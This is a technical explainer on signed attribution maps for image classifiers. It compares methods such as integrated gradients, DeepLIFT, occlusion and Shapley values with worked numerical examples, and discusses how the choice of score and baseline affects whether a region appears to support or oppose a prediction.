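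Huang and Liu tested the method on ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, images of skin lesions and photographs of places, using a different network for each. They also introduced a measure called RCAP, which reveals the highest-ranked pixels in stages and multiplies the network's confidence at each stage by those pixels' share of the map's total value. A map scores well if its brightest pixels are enough for the network to recognise the class and the rest of the map is dark.

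Guided AbsoluteGrad had the best RCAP of the gradient-based methods on all three datasets, at 0.438, 0.571 and 0.156. The next best, VarGrad, had 0.381, 0.508 and 0.123. Grad-CAM, which Huang and Liu treat as a separate type of method, beat both methods on the lesions and the places. On the standard deletion test, where the network's confidence should fall quickly as the highest-ranked pixels are removed, Guided AbsoluteGrad did best on the lesions, but several signed methods beat it on the other two datasets.

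The researchers then changed how five existing methods treated gradients and compared each version with the original. In the table, 1.00 means no change, and each cell lists the results for ImageNet, skin lesions and places, in that order. Insertion, the reverse of deletion, adds the highest-ranked pixels to an empty image. Higher is better for RCAP and insertion, and lower is better for deletion.

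| Version | RCAP | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive gradients only | 1.71, 1.00, 2.26 | 0.94, 0.96, 0.89 | 1.05, 1.00, 1.10 |
| Negative gradients only | 1.34, 0.98, 1.73 | 1.08, 1.02, 1.11 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 |
| Absolute gradients | 2.00, 0.98, 1.64 | 1.05, 0.98, 1.03 | 1.11, 1.01, 1.12 |
| Variance filter only | 2.62, 1.35, 3.20 | 0.96, 0.99, 0.97 | 1.13, 1.00, 1.20 |
| Absolute gradients and variance filter | 2.86, 1.35, 3.32 | 0.99, 0.98, 1.01 | 1.15, 1.00, 1.21 |

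Most of the improvement in RCAP came from the variance filter. Adding absolute gradients helped only slightly on two datasets and not at all on the lesion dataset. Using only positive gradients gave the best deletion results on every dataset. Absolute gradients did help with insertion, which is some evidence that magnitude contains useful information, but the table does not show that sign is unimportant.

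Huang and Liu also limited what their experiment can establish by using only images for which the network gave the correct class a probability above 90%. Opposing evidence probably matters least in such images. RCAP also rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, so a map gets no credit for correctly marking a region as opposing.

### Restoring the sign in entropy-regularised integrated gradients

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, ran a more direct test by comparing two versions of one method that differ only in the sign of the gradient. The method, ERIG, changes a black baseline into the image in 200 small steps. At each step $k$, the score changes by some amount $\delta f^{(k)}$, and ERIG divides this change among the pixels. The attribution of pixel $i$ is

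$$\phi_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\, \delta f^{(k)}, \qquad w_i^{(k)} = \frac{\exp\left((g_i^{(k)})^2/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((g_j^{(k)})^2/\tau\right)}$$

where $g_i^{(k)}$ is the pixel's gradient at that step. The setting $\tau$, usually 3 in the experiments, controls how strongly the weights favour pixels with large gradients. Squaring the gradient removes its sign, so every weight is positive.

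The attributions can still be negative, because the score may fall at some steps. Suppose there are two pixels and two steps. The score rises by 3 at the first step, when the pixels' weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and falls by 1 at the second, when the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. The first pixel gets 2.7 − 0.1 = 2.6 and the second gets 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. The second pixel's attribution is negative because its weight was large when the score fell.

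The signed version multiplies each weight by +1 or −1 to match the sign of the gradient at that step. Myana and colleagues compared the two versions on ImageNet with six networks. Each cell in the table gives the result for unsigned weights, then for signed weights. The last column shows how well the map overlaps with the object's outline.

| Network | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap (higher is better) |
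|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.489, 0.311 | 0.327, 0.700 | 0.162, 0.251 |
| EfficientNet | 0.452, 0.411 | 0.456, 0.714 | 0.109, 0.227 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.412, 0.311 | 0.363, 0.701 | 0.162, 0.217 |
| ViT-Base | 0.693, 0.412 | 0.490, 0.748 | 0.120, 0.184 |
| EVA-02 | 0.591, 0.421 | 0.537, 0.804 | 0.132, 0.190 |
| DeiT3 | 0.732, 0.436 | 0.556, 0.774 | 0.118, 0.248 |

Unsigned weights did better than signed weights on the insertion and deletion tests for every network. Signed weights did better on two localisation measures, overlap and the F1 score, but unsigned weights did better on a third, the share of pixels classified correctly as object or background. The unsigned maps were also less noisy and changed less when the researchers slightly altered the image.

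Myana and colleagues attribute the results to cancellation. They suggest that the gradient on an object tends to keep the same sign from step to step, while the gradient on the background often switches. With signed weights, the background's values largely cancel out, so the object stands out and the overlap improves. But the network may still respond to a background pixel whose gradient kept switching. Unsigned weights keep such pixels on the map, which improves scores on the insertion and deletion tests. Guided AbsoluteGrad relies on nearly the opposite assumption, that a gradient that changes sign marks an important pixel. Both assumptions could hold, since the two methods vary the image in different ways, but neither seems safe to assume.

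The comparison does not test whether either version identifies opposing regions, and both can fail to do so even for a linear model. In the four-region example, the gradients are the same at every step, so ERIG's weights never change, and the score rises steadily from 0 to 1. The table shows the results with $\tau = 3$.

| Region | Contribution | ERIG, unsigned weights | ERIG, signed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
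| A | +6 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| B | −4 | +0.13 | −0.13 |
| C | −3 | +0.69 | +0.69 |
| D | +2 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

With unsigned weights, all four attributions are positive, although B and C oppose the score. Signed weights reproduce the sign of the gradient, so B has the correct sign but C and D have the wrong one. A negative ERIG value means that a pixel had large weights while the score was falling, which does not show that the pixel caused the fall.

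### When an unsigned map is enough

*IECLA* found a similar difference between location and sign when it compared attribution methods with human judgements of which image regions supported or opposed an emotion. Some heatmap methods competed well at ranking and locating the important regions, even though their maps were unsigned.

Magnitude is enough for finding where the model's score is sensitive to change. For example, an unsigned map can support the claim that small changes to one patch would affect the score for "tumour" more than similar changes elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether that patch counted for or against "tumour".

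## Choosing the score that a region is said to oppose

When a classifier has more than two classes, the choice of score can decide whether a region counts as supporting or opposing the prediction.

### One feature and three scores

Consider a classifier with three classes, A, B and C. With one feature at its baseline value, the logits are 2, 1 and 0, so the classifier predicts A. The feature's actual value adds 0.5 to A's logit, 2 to B's and nothing to C's.

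| Score | Without the feature | With the feature | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 2 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Probability of A | 0.67 | 0.37 | −0.30 |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Logit of A minus logit of C | 2 | 2.5 | +0.5 |

The feature supports A's logit but opposes A's probability and A's lead over B. These results are consistent because the feature is evidence for A but stronger evidence for B. It also changes the prediction to B. If A and B were similar bird species, the feature could be a marking found in both but more typical of B.

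In the last row, the feature reduces A's lead over B but increases A's lead over C, so a claim about a difference must name what A is being compared with.

*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026), which uses concepts to explain choices between two classes, uses a logit difference as its score. A contribution to this score can be negative because something lowered A's logit or raised B's. In the example, both logits rose, A's by 0.5 and B's by 2. Reporting these two contributions alongside the difference removes the ambiguity.

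With only two classes, the probability and the logit difference always move in the same direction. Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), point out that a network with a single output for two classes needs no further comparison, because that output already acts as the logit difference. The tumour network described earlier has this design.

### Logits can shift without changing the prediction

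Adding the same amount $t$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{\exp(S_c + t)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k + t)} = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, conclude that two networks can give the same probabilities around an image but have very different logit gradients. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that someone could use this to manipulate the gradients arbitrarily without changing the classifier's predictions.

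Even the sign of a feature's contribution to a logit can differ between networks that give the same probabilities. Suppose a second network behaves like the one in the table, except that the feature also lowers every logit by 1. With the feature present, its logits are 1.5, 2 and −1 instead of 2.5, 3 and 0, and the probabilities are the same. The feature's contribution to A's logit is −0.5 instead of +0.5, but its contribution to A's lead over B is still −1.5. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both networks.

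*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) describes how a network trained to keep its attributions off the background can meet that requirement by shifting its logit maps without changing its predictions. The paper prevents this by using maps that compare one class with another.

An attribution for a logit can be accurate for that logit, but it doesn't establish how a region affected the choice between classes.

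### Explaining the probability

The gradient of a class's probability compares the class with all its rivals. For an input value $x$,

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c \sum_{k \neq c} P_k \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x} \right).$$

Each term in brackets is the gradient of a logit difference, and the most likely rival classes get the most weight. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same relationship for Grad-CAM maps before the final ReLU. Wang and Wang extend it to several other backpropagation-based methods. They call the result a weighted contrast because it is proportional to the class's map minus a weighted average of its rivals' maps. An analyst can compute it in one backward pass from the probability.

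The drawback is that the probability barely changes when it is close to 0 or 1. If a region cuts the logit difference between two classes by 2 points, the probability might fall only from 0.9999 to 0.9993. Lerma and Lucas warn that gradients of the probability tend to vanish in such cases. The log-odds avoid this problem:

$$\log \frac{P_c}{1 - P_c} = S_c - \log \sum_{k \neq c} \exp S_k$$

The log-odds rise whenever the probability rises, so a removal test gives a region the same sign under both scores. In the example, A's log-odds fall from 0.69 to −0.55. *DiffGradCAM* (2025), a variant of Grad-CAM, offers this kind of score as an option and recommends it when one rival dominates.

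Another option in *DiffGradCAM* subtracts the average of the rivals' logits. This score falls by 0.5 in the example, but the result depends on the number of classes. If there were 1,000 classes and the feature affected only A and B, B's increase of 2 would be divided by 999, and the score would rise by almost 0.5. Wang and Wang found that, with 200 bird species, subtracting the average gave maps almost identical to those from ordinary Grad-CAM.

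### Weak positive contributors

The feature in the example illustrates a general result from *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues. They define a weak positive contributor to a class as a feature that raises the class's logit, but too little to keep pace with its rivals. If $d_k$ is the feature's contribution to the logit of class $k$, the condition for class $y$ is

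$$1 < \exp(d_y) < \mathbb{E}_{k \neq y}\left[\exp(d_k)\right].$$

The left inequality means that the feature raises the logit of $y$. The right side is a weighted average over the other classes. Class $k$ has weight $P_k / (1 - P_y)$, calculated without the feature, so more likely classes again count more. By the theorem, a feature that makes a weak positive contribution to the logit makes a negative contribution to $P_y$.

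Adding $d_k$ to the logit $S_k$ multiplies $\exp S_k$ by $\exp(d_k)$. The softmax probability of class $y$ therefore falls if the sum of $\exp S_k$ over the other classes grows by a larger factor than $\exp S_y$.

In the example, B and C have weights of 0.73 and 0.27 without the feature. The average for A's rivals is therefore

$$0.73 \times e^2 + 0.27 \times e^0 \approx 5.67,$$

while $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$. Since 1 < 1.65 < 5.67, the feature is a weak positive contributor to A, and A's probability must fall.

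The weights depend on the rest of the image. If B's logit without the feature were −5 instead of 1, B's weight would be less than 0.01 and the average would be 1.04. The same feature would raise A's probability from 0.88 to 0.92, although it would still reduce A's lead over B by 1.5. A feature that lowers A's probability in one image can therefore raise it in another, even if its effect on each logit is the same in both images.

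Cai and colleagues show that an attribution method can correctly assign negative values to the object itself. Part of a bird can be evidence for the correct species and still lower that species' probability, because it is better evidence for a similar species. The theorem concerns the feature's true contribution, so even a perfect method would give that part a negative value. Cai and colleagues use this to explain misleading results from tests that retrain a network after removing features.

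The theorem does not show that the negative values on any particular map are correct. It also assumes the feature can be removed perfectly, and it applies to maps of the probability. Competition from other classes in the softmax cannot cause negative values on the object in a map of the correct class's logit.

### How logit and probability maps perform in tests

Wang and Wang tested a network on a photograph of a black-footed albatross. The network gave the albatross a probability of 22% and another seabird, the northern fulmar, 73%. They made a Grad-CAM map for the albatross's logit, without the final ReLU, and blurred the pixels where the map was negative. If those pixels had opposed the albatross's probability, blurring them should have raised that probability, but it fell below 5%. When they chose the pixels with the weighted contrast instead, the probability rose to 84%.

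They also ran a larger test on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, using images in which the second most likely class had a probability above 10%. They kept only the pixels marked as opposing that class, blurred the rest, and measured the class's share of the combined probability of the top two classes, which should have fallen. The average share, initially 0.29, rose to 0.42 with Grad-CAM maps of the logit but fell to 0.14 with the weighted contrast.

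Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the test with a network they trained themselves. The share rose from 0.29 to 0.40 with logit maps and fell to 0.20 with the weighted contrast. But they could not reproduce the look of the original heatmaps. Theirs had much larger negative areas, and they suspect this is because the original paper did not describe how the maps were drawn.

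Because this test compares classes, it favours the weighted contrast. Blurring may also have caused part of the rise with logit maps by removing evidence for both classes and moving the share towards one half. The results are good evidence that a negative region on a logit map may not oppose the class's probability, but they do not show that the maps are wrong about the logit.

Researchers disagree on which score works best in general. Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities for most methods, including integrated gradients, but suggest that Grad-CAM may do better with logits because of vanishing gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports nearly the reverse, with methods in the same family as Grad-CAM tending to do better with probabilities and methods that integrate gradients doing better with logits. The benchmark is stronger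 evidence about performance, because Lerma and Lucas rely mainly on mathematical arguments, but a better benchmark result is little help if the score doesn't match the analyst's question.

### Contrastive relevance

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, compared maps instead of changing the score. With the rules they used, layer-wise relevance propagation gave almost the same map for each of a network's top three classes, and a map for ten randomly chosen classes looked much the same.

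Their method, contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation, first computes a relevance map $R$ for the target class. It then computes a second map, $R_{\text{dual}}$, for a made-up class that represents everything except the target. The final map is

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\ R - R_{\text{dual}}).$$

Gu and colleagues construct the made-up class in two ways. CLRP1 divides the target's score equally among all the other classes, and CLRP2 reverses the signs of the target's last-layer weights. The target's map and the made-up class's map start from the same score, and relevance propagation conserves the total, so one can be subtracted from the other without rescaling.

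A pixel with a relevance of 0.5 for "zebra" and 0.2 for "not zebra" gets a final value of 0.3. If the values are 0.1 and 0.4, the difference is −0.3, which the method replaces with zero, so the published maps cannot show opposing regions. To find them, an analyst would need to keep the negative differences. With CLRP1, however, these differences compare the target with an evenly weighted mixture of classes, in which an implausible class counts as much as the closest rival.

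In photographs containing both zebras and elephants, ordinary relevance propagation highlighted both animals for either class, while the contrastive maps highlighted only the animal of the chosen class. Gu and colleagues also checked whether the strongest parts of each map fell inside a box around the object, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Both contrastive versions did consistently better than ordinary relevance propagation.

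In another test, they replaced a 9-by-9 patch around each map's highest point with average pixel values and measured how far the correct class's activation fell.

| Method | Average fall, AlexNet | Average fall, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

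The contrastive versions improved on ordinary relevance propagation, but only slightly for VGG16. Guided backpropagation did best there, even though its maps hardly depend on the class. The test measures only the correct class's activation, so a map gets no credit for distinguishing classes. It also examines only the most strongly supporting patch, so it gives no evidence about opposing regions. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their maps for similar classes still look alike, which is a serious limitation when the closest rival is a similar class.

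### Competition for pixels

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, propose a method that keeps some negative values. For each class, it multiplies each input value by the gradient of that class's logit with respect to that value, which gives each pixel one number per class. They treat these numbers as votes, which makes sense if the votes for a class add up to its logit. This is exactly true for ReLU networks without biases and was approximately true for the VGG-19 network they checked.

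The map for a class keeps a positive vote only if no other class receives a higher one, and a negative vote only if no other class receives a lower one. All other pixels become zero. In the example, if the votes match the feature's contributions of 0.5, 2 and 0, the feature disappears from A's map and stays on B's.

If the votes are accurate contributions, a feature that keeps a negative value on A's map lowers A's logit at least as much as any rival's, so it cannot raise A's probability or A's lead over any other class. Likewise, a feature that keeps a positive value cannot lower A's probability or lead. A feature with a value of zero can still affect the prediction. The feature in the example is zero on A's map, although it lowers A's probability by 0.30.

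A map that reflects what a network has learned should change when the network's layers are randomised. Gupta and Arora tested this on VGG-19. Whichever layer they randomised, an ordinary map of gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird, while the competitive map became almost blank. They found a similar difference with a network trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels. Adding competition to relevance propagation also made the bird much fainter after randomisation.

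The blank maps are partly a consequence of the rule, because with 1,000 classes and random votes, any one class would win very few pixels. The experiments show that competition removes outlines that do not depend on training, but they do not show that the remaining negative pixels lower the score. Gupta and Arora also tried gradients of the softmax outputs and report that this did not work well, in contrast to Wang and Wang's results.

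### Matching the score to the question

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes explanations of a prediction on its own from explanations relative to another class. Wang and Wang argue that people who ask why an image belongs to a class usually mean why that class and not the others. The logit for class A is suitable if the analyst wants to know what contributed to A's score before comparing classes. If the analyst wants to know why the network predicted A over the other classes, a score that depends on the other classes too is better.

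| Question | Suitable score | Effect of the example feature |
|---|---|---|
| Why A, considered on its own? | Logit of A | Supports A |
| Why A rather than B? | Logit of A minus logit of B | Opposes A |
| What lowers the model's confidence in A? | Probability of A, or its log-odds if the probability is near 0 or 1 | Opposes A |

In the question "why A rather than B?", the obvious choice for B is the runner-up. If the network made a mistake, A and B can instead be the predicted and correct classes, in either order. *CASE* chooses the classes that the network most often confuses with A across a dataset. This is useful for studying a recurring confusion, but those classes may not be plausible alternatives for a particular image.

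A report should state the score, the class, any rival class and the baseline, and whether the method removed negative values. It also helps to check whether the software explained logits or probabilities. Wang and Wang note that PyTorch classifiers usually end without a softmax, so tools such as Captum often explain the logit even when the method's inventors meant it to explain the probability. A clear statement of the example would be: "Compared with the baseline, this feature raises A's logit by 0.5 and B's by 2, which reduces A's lead over B by 1.5 and lowers A's probability from 0.67 to 0.37."

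## Computing signed contributions against a baseline

Gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and Shapley values all estimate a feature's contribution. For a linear model, they all give the weight times the difference from the baseline. In a deep network they can give different answers, because they treat interactions between features differently.

### A network with two inputs

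This network has two inputs, two hidden units and no biases, so every method can be worked through by hand:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-x_1 + 2x_2), \quad y = 3h_1 - h_2$$

The score is $y$, the input to explain is $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, and the baseline is $x_1 = x_2 = 0$. The table shows the score for every combination of actual and baseline values.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
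|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score rises with $h_1$ and falls with $h_2$. Raising $x_1$ tends to increase $h_1$ and decrease $h_2$, while raising $x_2$ has the opposite effects. So $x_1$ supports the score and $x_2$ opposes it, but the sizes of their contributions are less obvious.

### Gradient times input

The simplest method multiplies each input value by its signed gradient:

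$$x_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

At the input (1, 1), both ReLUs are active, so they pass the gradient through unchanged. The gradient is 3 × 2 − (−1) = 7 for $x_1$ and 3 × (−1) − 2 = −5 for $x_2$. Both inputs equal 1, so the attributions are also 7 and −5.

A negative value means that reducing the feature to zero would raise the score, if the score kept changing with the feature at its present rate. The method takes one forward and one backward pass. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, it matches one form of relevance propagation.

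Gradient times input does not require the analyst to choose a baseline, but *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* points out that it implicitly uses zero. On standardised images, the method therefore compares each pixel with the average image.

Multiplying the gradient by the input does not solve the earlier problem of a feature whose effect has levelled off. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the attribution is also zero.

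*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* describes the opposite error, using a ReLU with a bias of −10. When the input is just below 10, the output and the attribution are both zero. Just above 10, the output is still almost zero, but the attribution jumps to slightly more than 10.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at the image with an average of gradients between the baseline and the image:

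$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, the analyst creates a series of images that change gradually from the baseline to the actual image, computes the gradient for each, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between the image and the baseline.

In the two-input network, the images on the path from the baseline to the input are $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Both ReLUs are active for every $\alpha$ above zero, so the gradient is (7, −5) along the whole path, and the attribution is also (7, −5). Wang and colleagues give the general rule that, with a zero baseline, integrated gradients equals gradient times input for any model whose output scales in proportion to its input, such as a ReLU network without biases.

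The two methods give different attributions once a bias is added. Suppose $h_1$ becomes $\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5)$, which lowers the score at (1, 1) to 0.5. Gradient times input still gives 7 and −5, which add up to 2. With integrated gradients, $h_1$ is active for only half of the path from the baseline, so the attributions are 4 and −3.5, which add up to 0.5.

The number of steps affects accuracy. For the function that becomes flat at 1, the correct attribution at $x = 2$ is 1. The estimate is 0 with one step, 0.8 with five, and 0.96 with 25. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the attributions to within 5% of the correct total, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the score minus the baseline's score, and adding steps if they don't.

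A negative value means the feature's change from its baseline value lowered the score on balance, while all the other features were also changing. With a black baseline and ordinary brightness values, no pixel is below its baseline, so the attribution has the same sign as the average gradient.

This helps interpret a result from Sundararajan and colleagues for a network that grades diabetic eye disease. With a black baseline, the edges of lesions received positive values and the interiors negative ones. They conclude that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. The negative values mean that brightening the interior lowered the score, on average along the path from black, not that a lesion is evidence against disease.

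### DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule

DeepLIFT also compares the image with a baseline, which it calls a reference, but it doesn't need a series of intermediate images. It runs the network once on the baseline and once on the image, and records how much each unit's input and output changed. For a unit with input $z$ and output $h$, the Rescale rule uses the ratio of these changes in place of the gradient:

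$$m = \frac{h - h'}{z - z'}$$

where $z'$ and $h'$ are the values for the baseline. DeepLIFT calls this ratio a multiplier. Multipliers combine across layers in the same way as gradients: the method multiplies along each route from an input to the score and then adds up the routes. Finally, it multiplies the result by the input's difference from the baseline.

In the two-input network, the input and output of each ReLU both rise from 0 to 1, so both multipliers are 1. The result for $x_1$ is

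$$2 \times 1 \times 3 + (-1) \times 1 \times (-1) = 7,$$

and for $x_2$ it is

$$(-1) \times 1 \times 3 + 2 \times 1 \times (-1) = -5.$$

The sign has nearly the same meaning as in integrated gradients. In any network with one hidden layer and a linear output, the two methods agree exactly, because each unit's input changes at a constant rate between the baseline and the image. In deeper networks they can differ, but Ancona and colleagues found that their results were very highly correlated in most tests.

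They also found, however, that DeepLIFT gave poor results for networks that multiply one computed value by another, such as LSTMs, a type of text network. Its attributions for these networks no longer added up to the right total. The attention layers in transformers also multiply computed values, so an analyst should check the sum there too.

DeepLIFT can also give different answers for two networks that always produce the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues use this pair:

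$$f = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$$

At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because it depends only on the function a network computes, and $f$ and $g$ compute the same one. DeepLIFT's signs agree, but its negative contribution is twice as large for $g$ because the two networks are built differently.

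### Occlusion

Occlusion is a removal test applied to one feature or region at a time, with baseline values as the replacement.

Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the score from 2 to −2, so $x_1$ contributes 4. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the score from 2 to 6, so $x_2$ contributes −4. These contributions are smaller in magnitude than 7 and −5 because a ReLU's output cannot fall below zero. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the input of the first ReLU from 1 to −1, but its output falls only from 1 to 0.

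For images, analysts usually slide a patch across the picture, which doesn't require gradients. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* explains that when patches overlap, the software averages the results for each pixel. Covering a 224×224-pixel image with non-overlapping 16×16-pixel patches takes 196 model runs, plus one for the original image.

Patch size affects the attribution map. In one photograph that Ancona and colleagues tested, the map concentrated on the main subject only when they used large patches. Covering a small patch may have little effect if the surrounding area contains the same evidence, while a large patch may cover both supporting and opposing details.

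### Shapley values

A Shapley value measures what a feature adds to the score, averaged over every order in which one could switch features from their baseline values to their actual values. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $v(T)$ is the score when only the features in $T$ have their actual values, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n - |T| - 1)!}{n!} \left[ v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T) \right].$$

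With two features there are only two orders.

| Order | Score at each stage | Change from $x_1$ | Change from $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first | 0, 6, 2 | +6 | −4 |
| $x_2$ first | 0, −2, 2 | +4 | −2 |
| Average | | +5 | −3 |

A negative Shapley value means that introducing the feature lowered the score on average. It may still have raised the score in some orders.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Ten regions have 1,024 combinations of actual and baseline values, and 20 have more than a million, so software usually samples random orders of the regions instead. By the count in Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, 200 orders of 49 regions would need 9,800 runs. Grouping pixels into regions is essential, since even a 100-by-100 image has 10,000 pixels.

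The analyst must also decide what it means for a feature to be absent. The calculation above uses one fixed baseline. Sarpong and Commey explain that one can instead average over many baselines, or estimate the expected score given only the features that are present. These two alternatives can give different Shapley values when features depend on one another, as neighbouring pixels usually do.

### Why the sizes differ

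All five methods show $x_1$ supporting the score and $x_2$ opposing it, but they give different sizes for each effect. The table's second example is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$ with a zero baseline.

| Method | Two-input network | Sum | Minimum of 1 and 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 7, −5 | 2 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 7, −5 | 2 | 1, 0 | 1 |
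| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 7, −5 | 2 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 4, −4 | 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 5, −3 | 2 | ½, ½ | 1 |

Occlusion is the only method whose values for the network do not add up to 2, the drop in score when both inputs are removed. Its values, 4 and −4, correctly give the drop when either input is removed alone, but they add up to 0, so no single pair of numbers can match all three removals.

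Integrated gradients and Shapley values differ because they use different paths from the baseline to the input. Integrated gradients changes both inputs together, which keeps both ReLUs active. Shapley values change one input at a time, which leaves one of the ReLUs inactive for part of the path. As a result, integrated gradients attributes 7 to $x_1$, which is more than the output changes when $x_1$ is changed in either order.

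In the second example, it seems reasonable to give the smaller number all the credit, since it makes the output 1, but equally reasonable to divide the credit, since the output would be 0 if either number were missing. Sundararajan and colleagues, who compare integrated gradients with Shapley values on this example, call the choice between the two somewhat subjective. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* is more critical of giving one input all the credit, because doing so hides the other's relevance. The paper offers a second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, for such cases, but Captum currently supports only the Rescale rule.

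The methods can give opposite signs for the same input. For the score $|x - 2|$ at $x = 3$ with a zero baseline, gradient times input gives +3, while the other four methods give −1.

### Completeness and negative values

For integrated gradients, completeness follows from the way the method adds up changes. At each small step from the baseline to the image, the change in the score is the sum, over all features, of the gradient times the change in that feature. Adding up the steps gives the whole change in the score, and each feature's share of it is its attribution:

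$$\sum_i a_i = S(x) - S(x')$$

where $a_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$. Shapley values are also complete, since in every order the changes add up to the same total. DeepLIFT is complete unless the network multiplies computed values. Gradient times input is complete only in special cases, such as the network without biases.

If the positive attributions add up to $P$ and the negative ones to $-Q$, completeness requires

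$$Q = P - \left[ S(x) - S(x') \right].$$

If the supporting contributions add up to more than the total change in score, at least one other contribution must be negative. In the two-input network, the score rises by 2 and integrated gradients gives 7 to $x_1$, so $x_2$ must receive −5. Shapley values give 5 to $x_1$ and −3 to $x_2$.

If a method overestimates the support from one region but still produces the right total, it must underestimate the contribution of other regions, and a neutral region may become negative. Checking the total does not detect these errors. The values −5 and 7 also add up to 2, but both have the wrong sign.

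Percentages can also mislead when positive and negative contributions cancel. In a chemistry example, Sundararajan and colleagues report that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of a prediction score and all other pairs −3%. These figures are easy to understand because little cancels. In the two-input network, $x_1$ contributes 350% of the score and $x_2$ −250%, so the actual values are clearer.

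### How the baseline can reverse the sign

In the four-region example, moving only region C's baseline from 0 to −2 changes its contribution from −3 to +3. The baseline's score falls from 0 to −6, so the total to explain rises from 1 to 7. The attributions are complete in both cases, since the new contributions also sum to the total (6 − 4 + 3 + 2 = 7).

If 0 is average brightness and −2 is black, as in the earlier standardisation example, region C is correctly described as evidence against the class compared with an average patch and evidence for it compared with a black one. If the network expects standardised inputs, an analyst who passes zeros as a "black" baseline can therefore get the opposite sign from the one a black baseline would give.

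The two-input network behaves similarly. A baseline of (2, 2) has a score of 4, and integrated gradients then gives −7 to $x_1$ and +5 to $x_2$. Both signs have reversed, although the network and input are the same.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reports a similar effect in a network that models the Lorenz-63 system, a simple set of equations for chaotic motion. Changing the baseline changed which variables appeared important. The paper warns that an "important" variable may simply be the one furthest from the baseline.

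### Pixels that match the baseline

A pixel that equals its baseline value always receives zero attribution from these methods. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT multiply by the difference $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero. In occlusion and Shapley values, replacing the pixel with its baseline value changes nothing. Gradient times input has the same problem with any pixel whose value is zero.

A black baseline therefore hides both supporting and opposing evidence in black areas. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera. Its pixels receive no attribution, although they very likely helped the network recognise it. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for skin cancer images because dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma. The lesion, the part a doctor would most want explained,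 would receive almost no attribution.

In the two-input network, a baseline of (0, 1) matches the actual value of $x_2$. Integrated gradients then gives 4 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, although the gradient for $x_2$ is still −5. A zero on the map can therefore mean either that the feature has no effect or only that it equals its baseline. A second map with a different baseline helps distinguish these cases.

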